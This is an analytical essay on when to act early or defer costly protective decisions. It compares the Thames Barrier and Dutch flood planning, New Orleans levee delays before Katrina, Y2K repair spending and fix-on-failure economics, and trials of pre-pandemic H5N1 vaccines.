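In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that senior officials at the agency had told ministers the barrier might need replacing between 2050 and 2060 because of wear. Operators have used the gates more than anyone expected, and Rosanes, citing the same report in *London flood insurance rests on a barrier that may fail sooner*, writes that the structure has degraded faster as a result. The published date of 2070 is based instead on when storm tides will become too high for the barrier, which could wear out before then. The 2021 review had already concluded that the agency needed to understand future closures better.

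If the officials are right, the latest date for a decision has moved by much more than the change in the date of need suggests. A replacement could take up to 30 years to build, so an option might have to be chosen by 2030 if the replacement is needed by 2060, or by 2020, which has passed, if it is needed by 2050. With the 20 years assumed in 2012, the latest dates would be 2040 and 2030. The official deadline for choosing an option is still 2040, which is too late in all of these cases except a 20-year build for a replacement needed by 2060.

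The evidence for the earlier date is weaker than the evidence behind the published plan, because it consists of a newspaper's account of what officials said. On the record, the Environment Agency's director for flood risk confirmed only that the agency was assessing options for upgrading or replacing the barrier. The agency had added a summary of its 15-year monitoring review to the plan's home page, *Thames Estuary 2100 (TE2100)* (2023), on 6 August. The next full review of the plan has to start by 2030, and the decision now seems more likely to be made at that review than in 2040.

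One bad winter can reach the limit of 50 closures even when the average is far below it. Operators had closed the barrier more than 221 times since 1982, about five times a year on average, but 50 of those closures came in the winter of 2013–14. The Financial Times reported that the agency expects 50 closures a year by 2035, ten times the historical average. That is possible because, once the usual high tide is close to the closing level, a few more centimetres of sea level rise would make many ordinary tides high enough to require a closure. If the figure is right, the barrier will reach its limit 15 years before the upstream walls are due, and the agency will have to rely on better forecasts and fewer closures for river floods in the meantime.

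The walls may not be ready even then. The plan's most urgent step depends on private and other third-party owners, who are responsible for most of the defences upstream of the barrier. Rosanes reports doubts within the agency about whether it can persuade so many landowners to cooperate.

Cost estimates have also changed. The officials put a replacement at £20 billion or more, up from earlier public estimates of £6 billion to £9 billion. The Greenwich Wire gives the cost of the original barrier as £2.6 billion in today's money. The agency's estimate for all flood defence work on the estuary to 2100 was £16.2 billion, which was already 50% higher than in 2012. Inflation probably explains part of the increases in these estimates. But the calculations in the earlier sections treated the cost of acting later as known, and on the Thames it has turned out to be about as uncertain as the sea level.

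### Dutch deadlines in law

The Dutch Delta Programme uses many of the same ideas, some of which Dutch researchers developed. The larger difference is who has to act. Under the Delta Act, in force since 2012, a national Delta Commissioner proposes a programme each year, and the government sends it to parliament with the budget in September. A dedicated Delta Fund helps to pay for the work. The regional water boards, public authorities that levy their own taxes, manage most of the main dikes and share the cost of strengthening them with the national government. On the Thames, nobody has yet decided who is responsible for the £20 billion.

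The yearly report is better suited to catching projects that have fallen behind schedule, the kind of error that remained in the Thames plan for a decade. Using it to monitor sea level would be pointless, because at the recent rate the water on the Thames rises by less than half a centimetre between reports. The Dutch reconsider their main strategies every six years, and a separate group of experts looks for early signs that the climate or the economy is moving outside the expected range.

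The dates are also firmer. The flood standards that came from the cost-benefit work in the previous section took effect in 2017, and all the main defences must meet them by 2050. That meant strengthening at least 1,500 kilometres of dikes, or about 45 kilometres a year for 33 years. If someone publishes the number of kilometres finished, a shortfall in any one year is visible long before the deadline.

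A date in law has two weaknesses. It does not ensure that the work gets done, as the river dikes showed in 1995, when they fell short of their legal standard. The 2050 deadline is also fixed, so if the sea rises more slowly than expected, the law will still require the same work by the same year, whereas the Thames plan would allow its owners to wait. The Dutch have given up some of the value of waiting in exchange for a better chance that the work happens. They may not have given up much, since the Thames dates have so far only moved earlier.

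### New Orleans, 1965–2005

Hurricane Betsy flooded New Orleans in September 1965. Weeks later Congress authorised a system of levees, floodwalls and gates. The US Army Corps of Engineers would build it, and local authorities would help fund it and then maintain it. In September 2005 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, testified that the Corps had first expected to finish in about 13 years for $85 million. By the time Hurricane Katrina hit, the estimate was $738 million, the completion date was 2015, and the main parts of the system were 60% to 90% complete.

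This delay was much closer to the drift that Adner and Levinthal describe than to deferral. Nobody had planned it in order to learn something, and although the project had a sequence of steps, it had no trigger for the next step and no date by which failing to take it would count as a failure. The original design relied on gates to keep storm surges out of Lake Pontchartrain, on the city's northern side. In 1977 a federal court halted work on the gates because the environmental study was inadequate, and in the mid-1980s the Corps switched to higher levees along the shore. Technical problems, local opposition and tight budgets added more years of delay.

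The official engineering investigation found that unfinished work did not fully explain the flooding of New Orleans. The Corps set up the Interagency Performance Evaluation Task Force, a team of more than 150 experts from government, universities and industry, and the American Society of Civil Engineers reviewed its work. The team counted about 50 major breaches in the levees and floodwalls. In all but four, water flowed over the top and then washed away the soil that held the structure up.

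In the other four, the walls gave way before the water reached the height they were supposed to withstand. These walls stood along the 17th Street and London Avenue canals, which drain the centre of the city, and the Industrial Canal to the east. At 17th Street, the rising water pushed the wall outwards and opened a gap between it and the soil on the canal side. Water filled the gap and pressed on the wall much further down, until the soft clay underneath slid and took the wall with it. The designers had not allowed for such a gap. At London Avenue, water seeped through sand beneath the wall and weakened the ground on the dry side.

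These canal walls, which let much of the water into central New Orleans, were finished, so completing the rest of the system in 1978 or 1995 would not have made them stronger. Unfinished work did matter elsewhere. Water ran through a low gap the builders had left at the end of the floodwall on the Orleans Avenue canal, and some levees east of the city still lacked their last layer of earth.

Other sections were too low because the ground under New Orleans sinks and the Corps had used outdated reference levels to measure height. Some structures stood a foot or two lower than their designers intended, and a few had lost more. Only regular surveys and repeated raising would have solved this. Finishing the walls earlier would not have helped, since they would have had longer to sink. The investigators concluded that the defences were "a system in name only", because a ring of separate projects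 of different heights and strengths protects people only as well as its weakest part.

Water from several breaches mixed in the same low-lying districts, so nobody can divide the damage exactly between missing stages and bad design. The civil engineers' review attributed roughly two-thirds of the flooding to breaches, and most of the rest to rain and water that flowed over intact walls. The original plan might not have done better. The Government Accountability Office reported in December 2005 that Corps staff thought the flooding would have been worse with the lake gates, because that design had lower levees and the surge would probably have gone over them. A critic might discount this view because the Corps had changed the plan, but it is at least a reason not to assume that the abandoned first stage was the safe one.

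The federal government then paid about $14.5 billion for a rebuilt system, roughly 20 times the 2005 estimate for the old one. The costs are not directly comparable because the new defences are higher and stronger, and include a large surge barrier to the east and gates at the mouths of the drainage canals. They are designed to withstand a storm surge with a 1% chance of occurring in any year. Most were in place by 2011, and they held against Hurricane Ida in 2021. This larger system took about six years to build after the disaster, while the first was still unfinished after forty years of partial funding. A lack of money and political will had evidently slowed work before 2005 more than engineering had. The new levees are also sinking, and the Corps warned in 2019 that unless they were raised further, they might fall below the 1% standard as early as 2023.

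### Few cases and a slow hazard

Three programmes are too few to show how often staging works, especially since the Thames plan is well known as a model and the New Orleans defences as a failure. There is also no way to observe how London would have fared without a staged plan.

The absence of a flood in London is hardly any evidence that the plan was staged well either. The barrier protects the centre of the city against a storm tide with a 1 in 1,000 chance of occurring in any year. Over the 14 years since the agency adopted the plan, the chance of a tide at least that high was about 1.4%, so London would almost certainly have stayed dry under a badly staged plan too. The Thames record can be used to test whether reviews happen, whether they change anything, and whether the steps are completed on time. So far the reviews have happened a little late and have changed a good deal, but the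 largest steps are all still to come.

Sea level also gives planners an unusually long time to notice a change. Southend has measurements going back more than a century, and at the recent rate the water rises by less than 2 centimetres between five-year reviews, so a planner who misses a signal at one review can usually catch it at the next. But forecasters gave New Orleans only a few days' warning of Katrina, and the defences needed years to build. Any useful trigger for building them had to come from something slower than a storm, such as a survey of how far the levees had sunk.

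## Comparing early and late repairs for the year 2000

Planners on the Thames know roughly what a higher sea would do to London, but not when it will come. With the year 2000 computer problem, known as Y2K or the millennium bug, people knew when computers might fail but not how many would. Governments and firms spent between $200 billion and $500 billion on repairs, nearly all of it in the second half of the 1990s. When the date came, very little broke, even in countries that had started late and spent much less. People still disagree about whether the early starters wasted a good deal of money or their work protected the latecomers as well.

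### The fault and its repairs

Programmers in the 1960s and 1970s saved scarce memory by storing years as two digits. In 1999, a program that worked out the age of someone born in 1965 correctly calculated 99 − 65 = 34, but in 2000 it calculated 00 − 65 = −65. A program that sorted records by date put January 2000 before December 1999. Some failures came before 2000, in programs that used later dates. Thomas (2017) reports in *What Really Happened in Y2K?* that one in ten Visa card machines could not handle cards that expired after 1999, so Visa asked its banks to stop issuing such cards temporarily. Thomas led the consultancy Deloitte's international Y2K work in the 1990s and is not a neutral witness, but many of the examples are specific enough to be useful.

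Programmers had four main ways to deal with the fault:

- Expansion meant rewriting every date with a four-digit year. This was a permanent cure, but every program, file and database that exchanged dates had to change in step.
- Windowing kept the two digits and added a rule for guessing the century, for example that 00 to 19 meant 2000 to 2019 and 20 to 99 meant 1920 to 1999. It was cheaper, but this rule stops working in 2020, and two systems with different cut-off years can read the same date a century apart.
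- Replacement meant buying a new system. Firms often added new features at the same time, ran late and cut the testing short.
- Setting the clock back meant telling the computer that it was an earlier year, such as 1972, which has the same calendar as 2000.

Windowing and setting clocks back were common ways to defer the permanent repair to a time when the owner might be replacing the system anyway. According to *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), a report by the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, most repairs outside the United States were temporary clock changes.

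*The Economics of Y2K and the Impact on the United States* (Brown and Campbell, 1999), a study for the US Department of Commerce, explains that most of the money was spent on finding faults and testing the repairs, rather than on the repairs themselves. The railway company Union Pacific had 12 million lines of code to convert and expected the job to take 100 people a year. Testing was necessary because repairs can introduce new errors. Some experts found that 5% to 10% of the software they had repaired and checked extensively was still defective in some way.

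This is the attraction of fix on failure, which means leaving a system unrepaired until it goes wrong and then repairing it. The failure helps to show where the fault is, and the owner never pays to search the systems that have none. Write *K* for the cost of searching and testing a system in advance, *p* for the probability that it has a fault, *r* for the cost of the repair, and *H* for the harm done between the failure and the repair. Checking in advance costs *K* + *pr* on average, and fix on failure costs *p*(*r* + *H*). The repair cost *pr* appears in both, so it cancels, and checking in advance is worth the money only when

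*K* < *pH*

This assumes that a repair costs the same before and after the failure, which would not be true if thousands of firms needed the same programmers in the same week.

Most organisations applied a rough version of this rule. They began with "mission-critical" systems, the ones they could not operate without, and left much of the rest until the last minute or after the New Year. The US government gave special attention to 43 programmes, including food stamps, Medicare and weather forecasting. In one survey, about 10% of businesses were using fix on failure for equipment with embedded chips, the small processors inside machines such as pumps and lifts. The dispute is therefore more about how many systems to fix on failure than about whether to use the approach at all.

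### What the US government paid

The best cost record comes from the federal government. GAO's *Year 2000 Computing Challenge* (1999), testimony by Congress's auditors, lists quarterly cost estimates from the 24 largest departments and agencies. The total rose from $2.3 billion in February 1997 to $4.7 billion a year later, $7.5 billion in February 1999 and $8.7 billion in May 1999. If delay had raised costs, these figures might show by how much.

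Part of the increase comes from a change in how costs were counted. The early totals came from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House's budget office, while those from August 1998 onwards are GAO's sums of what the agencies submitted. OMB's total for May 1999 was about $8.0 billion, $688 million lower than GAO's. It left out, among other items, $311 million that the agency in charge of Medicare thought it might need for emergencies. OMB later put the federal bill at $8.34 billion.

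Much of the remaining increase seems to come from wider scope. In 1998 Congress approved $3.35 billion in emergency funds, and the civilian agencies explained how they planned to spend their share.

| Planned use of civilian emergency funds by May 1999 | $ million |
|---|---|
| Repairing, testing and installing systems | 720 |
| Other, mainly new personal computers and network equipment | 655 |
| Outreach to other organisations | 137 |
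| Independent checks of the repairs | 98 |
| Contingency planning | 77 |
| Embedded systems | 36 |

New computers, outreach, independent checks and contingency plans account for 56% of this money, and many agencies had not included them in their original plans for the year. The Defense Department intended to spend all of its $935 million on testing, contingency planning and trial operations. However, these categories do not cleanly separate the costs of wider scope from the costs of delay. An agency with more time might have upgraded some of the computers it replaced, and would have had less need for contingency plans. Nobody can now work out exactly how much of the money went to each, because nine of the 24 agencies did not track their actual costs separately.

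The first estimates were also far too low. The Department of Health and Human Services raised its figure from $91 million to $1.1 billion in 27 months. Rising prices cannot explain this twelvefold increase, because the price of repairing software was falling. The International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000), which the United Nations and the World Bank set up to help governments share information, reports that repairs to business software cost $1 to $2 per line in 1996. The price then fell to a few cents because automatic tools became very good at finding and correcting the fault, although experts had expected a shortage of programmers to push it above $4 by 1998.

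Delaying repairs did cause problems, but much of the disruption was to other work. The Medicare agency postponed all or part of seven provisions of a 1997 budget law because its programmers were busy. Congress delayed the start of 13 tax provisions for the same reason, and the State Department stopped developing other systems. GAO warned that the backlog could be expensive and that weaknesses in computer security also needed attention.

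The cheapest time to make repairs was much earlier. Programmers had known about the fault for decades, and owners could have corrected it at almost no extra cost whenever they replaced a system. Umpleby makes this point in *Why the Century Date Change Occurred So Smoothly*, although he thinks the later repairs were essential. Repairs therefore seem to have been nearly free as part of ordinary upgrades in the 1980s, expensive for the organisations that went first in the mid-1990s, and cheap again for those that followed in 1999.

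### Embedded chips and information that came late

Embedded chips worried engineers more than software, which could be inspected. Many chips were sealed inside equipment, and nobody had a list of which ones kept track of the date. In late 1998 and early 1999, experts told the Senate committee to expect 2% to 3% of them to fail. Analysis of tests in the last quarter of 1999 put the rate at 0.001%.

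One oil company had more than 40,000 microprocessors on its offshore platforms. At the first rate, the company would have expected 800 to 1,200 failures, and at the second, fewer than one. Suppose checking a chip costs $100 (an invented figure). By the rule above, a failure rate of 2.5% makes the check worthwhile if a failure would do more than $4,000 of damage. At 0.001%, the damage would have to exceed $10 million. At the lower rate, checking would have been worthwhile only for the few chips whose failure could cause a disaster.

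The two rates may not measure exactly the same thing. The food company Kraft tested 832 industrial controllers and found that about 10% used dates in some way. Of those, 4% had a problem, which is about three controllers, or 0.4% of the total. Even a real fault might only print the wrong year in a log. The International Y2K Cooperation Center found that in electricity and telephone networks, a chip "failure" often produced incorrect management information without interrupting service. Asking early on what such failures would do would have reduced some of the alarm without any new tests.

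Most of the money had been spent by the time the lower figure appeared. Brown and Campbell estimate that American spending on Y2K was about $30 billion a year in 1998 and 1999 and would total roughly $100 billion.

Waiting would not have produced the lower figure sooner, because engineers learned that most chips were harmless by testing them. Sea level is different, since anyone with a tide gauge can learn about it by letting time pass. If every owner had waited for a reliable failure rate, there would have been no test results to calculate it from. The first owners to test paid for information that other owners could then use for free.

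A failure at an aluminium plant on 31 December 1996 shows how valuable this could be. The plant's control system subtracted the number of days already counted from 366. On the 366th day of that leap year the result was zero, which the programmers had not allowed for, and the system shut the plant down, damaging equipment. Staff at a sister plant in Tasmania, which ran the same software, heard about the failure in time to switch to manual control, which by Thomas's account saved millions of dollars.

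The incident also weakens an argument in *The Y2K scare* (Quiggin, 2004), by an Australian economist who had criticised the Y2K programmes in newspaper columns while they were still running. Quiggin argues that no sensible designer would make a machine depend on knowing the date, because it would stop working whenever someone changed the battery. He adds that leap years had tested date calculations for decades without any publicity about serious problems. He was right about the great majority of chips, but a leap year had stopped a large factory, and most people never heard of it.

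### The countries and firms that started late

Italy is the most discussed latecomer. Its government appointed a coordinator only in late 1998, and for months he had no office, staff or budget. In November 1999 a British business group advised travellers to avoid Italy, Germany and several other countries for five weeks around the New Year. Russia worried foreign governments more than Italy did, because of its nuclear reactors. In the United States, surveys showed that many of the country's 23 million small businesses were not ready.

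The failures that followed were mostly minor. In Italy, court computers in Naples and Venice failed, a court in Bari lost its data for 1999, and Telecom Italia had billing errors. In Russia, some telephone switches failed and a broken boiler pump left 8,900 people without heat. The Senate committee could not confirm that the date had caused every incident on its list. Few American small businesses reported any problems.

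Quiggin concludes that fix on failure would have been adequate for all but a few critical systems, and that the evidence for this was decisive by mid-1999. He relies on a forecast by the consultants Gartner that 35% of failures would occur during 1999, because many programs work with future dates and many organisations begin their financial year early. That forecast implied about twice as many failures in 2000 as in 1999. No failures of critical systems had been reported so far in 1999, even among badly prepared organisations, so he argues that the best estimate of such failures in 2000 was also zero.

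This is good evidence against a general collapse, but weaker evidence against a few disasters. Suppose five critical failures were due worldwide, and each had a 35% chance of falling in 1999. The chance that none did would be 0.65⁵, or about 12%. The 1999 failures were also milder. Brown and Campbell note that errors before the date change tended to affect forecasting and scheduling, which an organisation can often do without for a while. A control system that went wrong only at midnight on 31 December would have shown no fault earlier in the year.

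Even if Quiggin is right about mid-1999, acting on the evidence then would have saved only a small part of the money. At $30 billion a year, the United States had perhaps $15 billion of its $100 billion left to spend. Saving more would have required reaching the same conclusion in 1997, when there was much less evidence.

The Senate committee was surprised by the calm abroad and offered four explanations besides the difficulty of getting accurate information about other countries.

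The best-supported explanation is that latecomers copied the tools and lessons of the early starters. The fall in the price of repairs per line of code is direct evidence for this. Latecomers also knew which equipment to check. Umpleby, who attended a conference of Y2K managers in January 2000, reports that only six to eight manufacturers made the control systems that caused the most concern in power, water and gas networks.

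The second explanation is that multinational companies carried out repairs abroad. When Italy's coordinator began asking the main utilities about their systems, they said they had already fixed them. Umpleby's explanation is that multinationals had been working with their Italian suppliers for some time and nobody had told the government. This is plausible, but it rests on what managers said at one conference.

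The committee also thought forecasters had underestimated how much work the latecomers did in the last two months of 1999. It gave no count of those repairs, so this is the weakest of the four.

Finally, staff could run equipment by hand when automatic controls failed, as operators did at fossil-fuel power stations in Russia and Ukraine. Many organisations had extra staff on duty at midnight. It also helped that 1 January was a Saturday and much equipment was switched off. This explanation supports Quiggin as much as the committee, because the owners of a power station did not have to correct a fault in advance if staff could run the station by hand until it was fixed.

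Many devices were the same model from the same maker, so one country could copy another's repairs. Quiggin finds this hard to accept, arguing that if the danger lay in vast numbers of individual devices, each country would have had to check its own, but that assumes every device was different. Small businesses benefited similarly, because they mostly ran standard software that its makers had already corrected. Some merchants did not install a free update to their card-payment software, and their customers' cards were charged more than once. A small trucking firm in Portland that skipped an update lost access to its accounts. These firms survived by making repairs only after something failed, which they could do because someone else had already written the repair.

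### What the comparison can show

Comparing the countries properly requires knowing how many computers each had. The Cooperation Center used telephone lines as a rough substitute. In 1999, Sweden spent $318 per line on Y2K, the United States $195, Italy $97, Venezuela $38 and Bulgaria $2. These figures leave out earlier years, when the United States had already spent heavily, so the gap in total spending was wider. Still, Italy clearly did some repair work. At 1999 prices, $97 per line may have paid for as much of it as a far larger sum would have in 1996.

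Defenders of the repair programmes reply that countries such as Italy needed less repair work because they depended less on computers. Quiggin calls this absurd for a rich country, and adds that the least modern countries should have had the oldest and most vulnerable software. His objection is strong for Italy but weaker for a country like Paraguay, where water and electricity systems were largely manual.

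The failure counts are also unreliable. The Senate committee noted that 32 countries, including Britain, Germany and Australia, reported no incidents to the official international website, although reliable news services had found many. Companies had no reason to publicise mistakes they had already corrected. In surveys before the date change, more than 70% of American companies said they had already had Y2K failures, and the public had noticed almost none of them. But this under-reporting partly supports the sceptics' case, because a failure that an owner can correct before customers notice is a good candidate for fix on failure.

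A fair test would compare similar computers, some repaired and some not. *Were the Y2K Preparations in Vain?*, a short explainer from early 2000, mentions something close to such a test. An American state left three of its computers unrepaired, and all three shut down on 1 January. That shows the fault could stop a machine, but we can't infer much about other computers from these three, which the state may have picked because it expected them to fail.

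The main limit of the comparison is that every latecomer had early starters to learn from. It suggests that one more country could probably have started late without serious harm. Quiggin asks why Australia, which spent an estimated 12 billion Australian dollars, did not copy Italy, and nobody seems to have given him a good answer. But the comparison cannot show what would have happened if the United States and the large multinationals had waited too. In that case, there would have been fewer tools, fewer lists of faulty equipment and far more firms looking for programmers in January 2000.

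The US government did defer one decision successfully. In early 1999 it had to decide whether to send emergency supplies overseas and evacuate the families of Americans working in the countries most at risk. It had embassy staff question local utilities, international organisations and multinational companies for several months. By November the answers were reassuring, and it decided against both, though it allowed embassy staff in Russia and Ukraine to leave. Waiting made sense because an evacuation takes weeks, whereas repairing a large organisation's software could take years.

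### Faults that testing found, and one that it missed

The strongest evidence for early checking comes from tests in which engineers set clocks forward. In mid-1998 a Swedish nuclear plant set its reactor's computers to 1 January 2000, and they shut the reactor down. When Chrysler ran the same kind of test at a car factory in 1997, the security system would not let anyone in or out, and the clocks that recorded working hours failed. Thomas also lists a fault that would have stopped Britain's Rapier anti-aircraft missiles from firing, and faults on ships that would have disabled steering and fire detection.

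Some of these faults would have been dangerous to leave until they caused a failure, but others would not. The Swedish reactor shut down, as a reactor should when its computers malfunction, and Chrysler could have dealt with its fault by propping a door open. Thomas's list includes the faults that people remembered but leaves out the thousands of tests that found nothing, so we can't use it to judge how often a search was worth its cost.

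The most serious known harm came from a laboratory at the Northern General Hospital in Sheffield, England. It used a computer program to estimate a pregnant woman's chance of having a baby with Down's syndrome from her blood results, age, weight and length of pregnancy. From 4 January 2000, the program got the ages wrong. The Independent's *Millennium bug caused error in Down's screening* reports that about 150 women received a low-risk result when they should have received a high-risk one, and so were not offered further tests in time. Four of them had babies with Down's syndrome, and two others had late abortions.

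The fault lasted 20 weeks, until 24 May, although staff outside the laboratory noticed something wrong almost at once. Chozos's *Error handling in NHS screening programmes* reconstructs the events from the official inquiry. In January a senior maternity nurse telephoned the laboratory several times because it was reporting fewer high-risk results than she expected. The person who had tested the program for Y2K faults dismissed her concern, and nobody logged it. A midwife at another hospital began raising the same problem in March and eventually wrote a formal letter. In May, staff asked the laboratory to correct two wrong dates of birth, but the corrections did not change the calculated risk. The laboratory then called the software's maintainer, who found and corrected the fault in 37 minutes.

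The laboratory had not planned to fix on failure. It had tested the program and trusted it, which was part of the trouble. But the case shows that *H* depends on how long a failure goes unrecognised. The repair took less than an hour, and almost all the harm built up before anyone recognised the problem. When a ticket machine stops working, the first passenger notices, but a program that prints a believable number can be wrong for months, and in pregnancy a correct result may then come too late to be of use.

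### Blame, lawsuits and overspending

Few large organisations admitted to using fix on failure, even if it would have been enough for many systems. Quiggin thinks this was because of how people expected others to assign blame. A manager who recommended waiting would get little credit for the money saved, but might lose their job if a system failed. Recommending that everything be checked carried almost no risk, because if nothing went wrong at New Year, the checks would seem to have worked.

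The threat of lawsuits made the imbalance worse. The fault was easy to explain to a jury, and everyone had known about it in advance, so a company that had chosen to wait would have had a poor defence. Quiggin uses this to explain why English-speaking countries, where people rely more on the courts for compensation, spent so heavily. Auditors added to the pressure. By 1997 most audit firms had told clients that they could not approve their accounts without proof that essential systems would work. Some suppliers took advantage by refusing to certify equipment that contained no clock, so that customers would buy replacements.

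Congress tried to reduce the legal risk. In October 1998 it limited the liability of companies that shared information about Y2K in good faith, which probably helped latecomers learn from others. In July 1999 it passed a law to discourage frivolous lawsuits, but by then most of the money had already been spent.

The research company IDC estimated that up to $41 billion of the $122 billion American companies spent on Y2K had been unnecessary, according to ESJ's *After Midnight* (2000). IDC blamed this "hype tax" on media stories and the threat of lawsuits. The estimate amounts to at most about a third of the spending, whereas Quiggin judged that most of the money was wasted. The head of New Zealand's Y2K commission rejected IDC's estimate, saying the company had compared heavy spenders with countries that depended much less on technology.

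Another weakness of the estimate is that it includes the cost of the standby capacity that makes fix on failure possible. According to Accountancy Age's *World has massively overspent on millennium bug 'hype tax', claim researchers*, it drew on interviews with 10,000 companies and included contingency planning and pay for extra staff on duty over the New Year weekend. A firm that cut its advance repairs would have needed more of these staff.

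Some of the money also went on things that firms would have bought anyway, or that were useful for other reasons. Many organisations made their first complete list of their computer systems, which is a form of general preparedness. The National Research Council cites a 2006 study in which companies that had invested heavily in technology before 2000 were better placed for online business afterwards. Those companies may have been better managed, so the study is weak evidence that the Y2K work itself helped them.

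### Systems that could have waited

In *Y2K*, looking back after 25 years, Quiggin still defends fix on failure but exempts critical systems that need exact timing. That exemption is too narrow, because the Sheffield program did not need exact timing and few people would have grouped it with reactors and missiles.

Repairs to a system could safely wait if its failure would be obvious at once, people could manage without it for a few days, and they could undo any damage. Cash registers, ticket machines, office fax machines, most small firms' accounts and many billing systems met these conditions. When a New York video shop's computer recorded a film as 100 years overdue and charged the customer $91,250, the error was obvious and nobody was likely to pay. Early repair of such systems could even do harm. In Manatee County, Florida, changes intended to prevent Y2K faults caused errors that delayed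 20,000 customers' utility bills by a month.

Large payment systems are a harder case. Their owners could correct each mistake, but correcting millions would be slow, and people who live on benefits cannot wait long for their money. Checking these systems early was reasonable, as it was for networks that other organisations depended on, such as electricity and telephones.

Repairs could not wait for systems that could kill people or destroy equipment, or for those that might give wrong answers without anyone noticing. Kraft treated all 832 of its controllers as critical because a faulty one might undercook food without any visible sign. A simple check can greatly reduce the harm from such faults even when a full search for them is too expensive. The Sheffield laboratory could have calculated a few women's results by hand in the first week of January and compared them with the computer's.

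## Trials of H5N1 vaccines made before a pandemic

A government buying bird flu vaccine does not know which strain will cause a pandemic or, unlike computer owners in 1999, when the threat will arrive. H5N1 is a bird influenza virus, named after two proteins on its surface, that sometimes infects people who handle sick animals. *H5N1 Influenza Virus Vaccine*, a set of questions and answers from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), reports 291 confirmed human cases between 2003 and April 2007, 172 of them fatal. The virus rarely spread between people, but a strain that did so easily could start a pandemic.

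A pre-pandemic vaccine is made against an animal flu strain before any strain spreads easily among people, so its buyer has to guess which strain will cause a pandemic. H5N1 has evolved into many branches, called clades, and antibodies that block one clade may do little against another. The FDA warned that the first H5N1 vaccine it licensed would probably not work if the pandemic strain was substantially different. Buyers can avoid guessing by waiting for the pandemic strain, but manufacturers then need months to grow the virus, and much of the harm may occur before the vaccine arrives. This happened in 2009, when a lot of swine flu vaccine arrived after the autumn wave.

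### A weak first vaccine

*Safety and Immunogenicity of an Inactivated Subvirion Influenza A (H5N1) Vaccine* (Treanor, Campbell and colleagues, 2006) reports the small trial behind the first US licence for an H5N1 vaccine. The researchers randomly assigned 451 healthy adults to two injections of either a placebo or one of four doses of antigen, the viral protein that the immune system learns to recognise. They then measured how far each person's blood serum could be diluted and still block the virus. A result of 1:40 means that serum diluted forty times still worked, a level that researchers associate with protection against ordinary flu.

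At the largest dose, 90 micrograms, 54% of people reached that level. The share fell to 43% at 45 micrograms, 22% at 15 and 9% at 7.5. When the FDA licensed the vaccine in April 2007, it reported 45% for the largest dose.

Such a large dose would have severely limited supply in a pandemic. Ordinary flu vaccine at the time contained 45 micrograms of antigen, split among three viruses, while the H5N1 vaccine needed 180 micrograms per person over two injections. A factory that normally supplied 100 million people could therefore supply only 25 million, even if H5N1 grew as well as ordinary strains. If 45% of those people responded, about 11 million would reach the target antibody level.

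The government bought the vaccine for its national stockpile anyway. Officials hoped it would give them time to develop a better-matched one, according to *FDA approves first H5N1 vaccine* (2007), by the news service of CIDRAP, an infectious disease research centre at the University of Minnesota. This hope was reasonable for the people who would be vaccinated first, but the stockpile could not have protected the whole country.

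### Less antigen and wider cover

An adjuvant is an added ingredient that strengthens the immune response, so each person needs less antigen. *Antigen sparing and cross-reactive immunity with an adjuvanted rH5N1 prototype pandemic influenza vaccine* (Leroux-Roels and colleagues, 2007) reports a trial of an oil-in-water adjuvant made by GlaxoSmithKline (GSK), which paid for the trial. The researchers randomly assigned 400 adults to eight groups, one for each of four antigen doses with and without the adjuvant. According to NEJM Clinician, a digest for doctors, 84% of people responded to two injections of the smallest dose, 3.8 micrograms, with the adjuvant, compared with 4% in the comparison group.

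Participants were randomly assigned to get the adjuvant or not, so the adjuvant is the likely cause of such a large gap. At 7.6 micrograms per person, the factory in the example above could supply almost 600 million people instead of 25 million, if it also had enough adjuvant.

The adjuvant also seemed to make it less risky to choose a strain in advance. CIDRAP reported in 2007 that more than 75% of the people given the smallest dose had antibodies against an H5N1 virus from a different clade. But later experience suggests that buyers should not count on this. The 2018 review *Avian Influenza A Virus Pandemic Preparedness and Vaccine Development* concludes that it is difficult to predict whether a vaccine against one clade will protect against another. In ferrets, the vaccine that the European Union bought in 2024 produced antibodies against several viruses of its own clade, but not against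 one strain from Ghana in that clade or against viruses from outside it.

Another weakness of vaccinating people years ahead is that antibodies fade. *MF59-Adjuvanted H5N1 Vaccine Induces Immunologic Memory and Heterotypic Antibody Responses* reports a trial of a vaccine with a different adjuvant in 486 adults. Between 72% and 87% reached the target antibody level after two injections. Six months later, among those on the lower dose, only 18% of younger adults and 21% of those over 60 were still above it. A booster raised these shares to 90% and 84%. By this measure, most people vaccinated a year before a pandemic would be unprotected when it began, but they would respond well to another injection.

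### Priming as a first step

Priming means vaccinating people with an older strain so that their immune systems respond faster to a newer one. The first vaccination leaves memory B cells, long-lived cells that produce antibodies quickly when exposed to a similar virus. Researchers could test priming only because a few people had volunteered for bird flu vaccine trials in the late 1990s.

Goji, Nolan and colleagues (2008), in *Immune responses of healthy subjects to a single dose*, studied 37 people who had received a vaccine against the 1997 Hong Kong strain. In 2006, eight years after that first vaccination, the researchers gave them one injection of a vaccine against the newer Vietnam strain. Of the 37, 68% responded, compared with 43% of people who had not received the earlier vaccine and were given two injections of the same size.

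*Fast rise of broadly cross-reactive antibodies* (Galli and colleagues, 2009) reports a similar study of 54 adults, 24 of whom had been in trials between 1999 and 2001. Those who had first received an adjuvanted vaccine responded better than those who had first received a plain one. Khurana, Coyle and colleagues (2014) studied blood from volunteers with the same history and report that primed people had high antibody levels within seven days of a single booster. In most trials, unprimed people needed two injections three or four weeks apart and then several more weeks.

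The adjuvant in the first vaccine mattered in other trials too. *Long-term booster schedules with AS03A-adjuvanted heterologous H5N1 vaccines* tested a booster of a different strain 6, 12 or 36 months after the first course, and the booster worked well at each interval. At six months, people whose first course had no adjuvant responded much less, even though they received two boosters instead of one. On this evidence, the unadjuvanted vaccine the United States licensed in 2007 was probably a poor choice for priming.

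Priming is a form of staging in which a government gives the first injection now and a booster only if a pandemic strain appears. This makes the later response faster. In an invented example, a country of 20 million people can obtain 2 million doses of matched vaccine a week. It would need 20 weeks to obtain two doses for everyone, but only 10 if everyone were already primed and needed one.

However, a government cannot undo a vaccination. If no pandemic comes, primed people will have accepted the side effects without any benefit, and early trials are too small to rule out rare ones. In the American trial, 103 people received the full dose. If none of them had a particular reaction, its true rate could still be as high as 3%. A trial of that size would almost certainly miss a reaction that occurs in 1 person in 10,000, but such a reaction would affect 2,000 people in the invented country.

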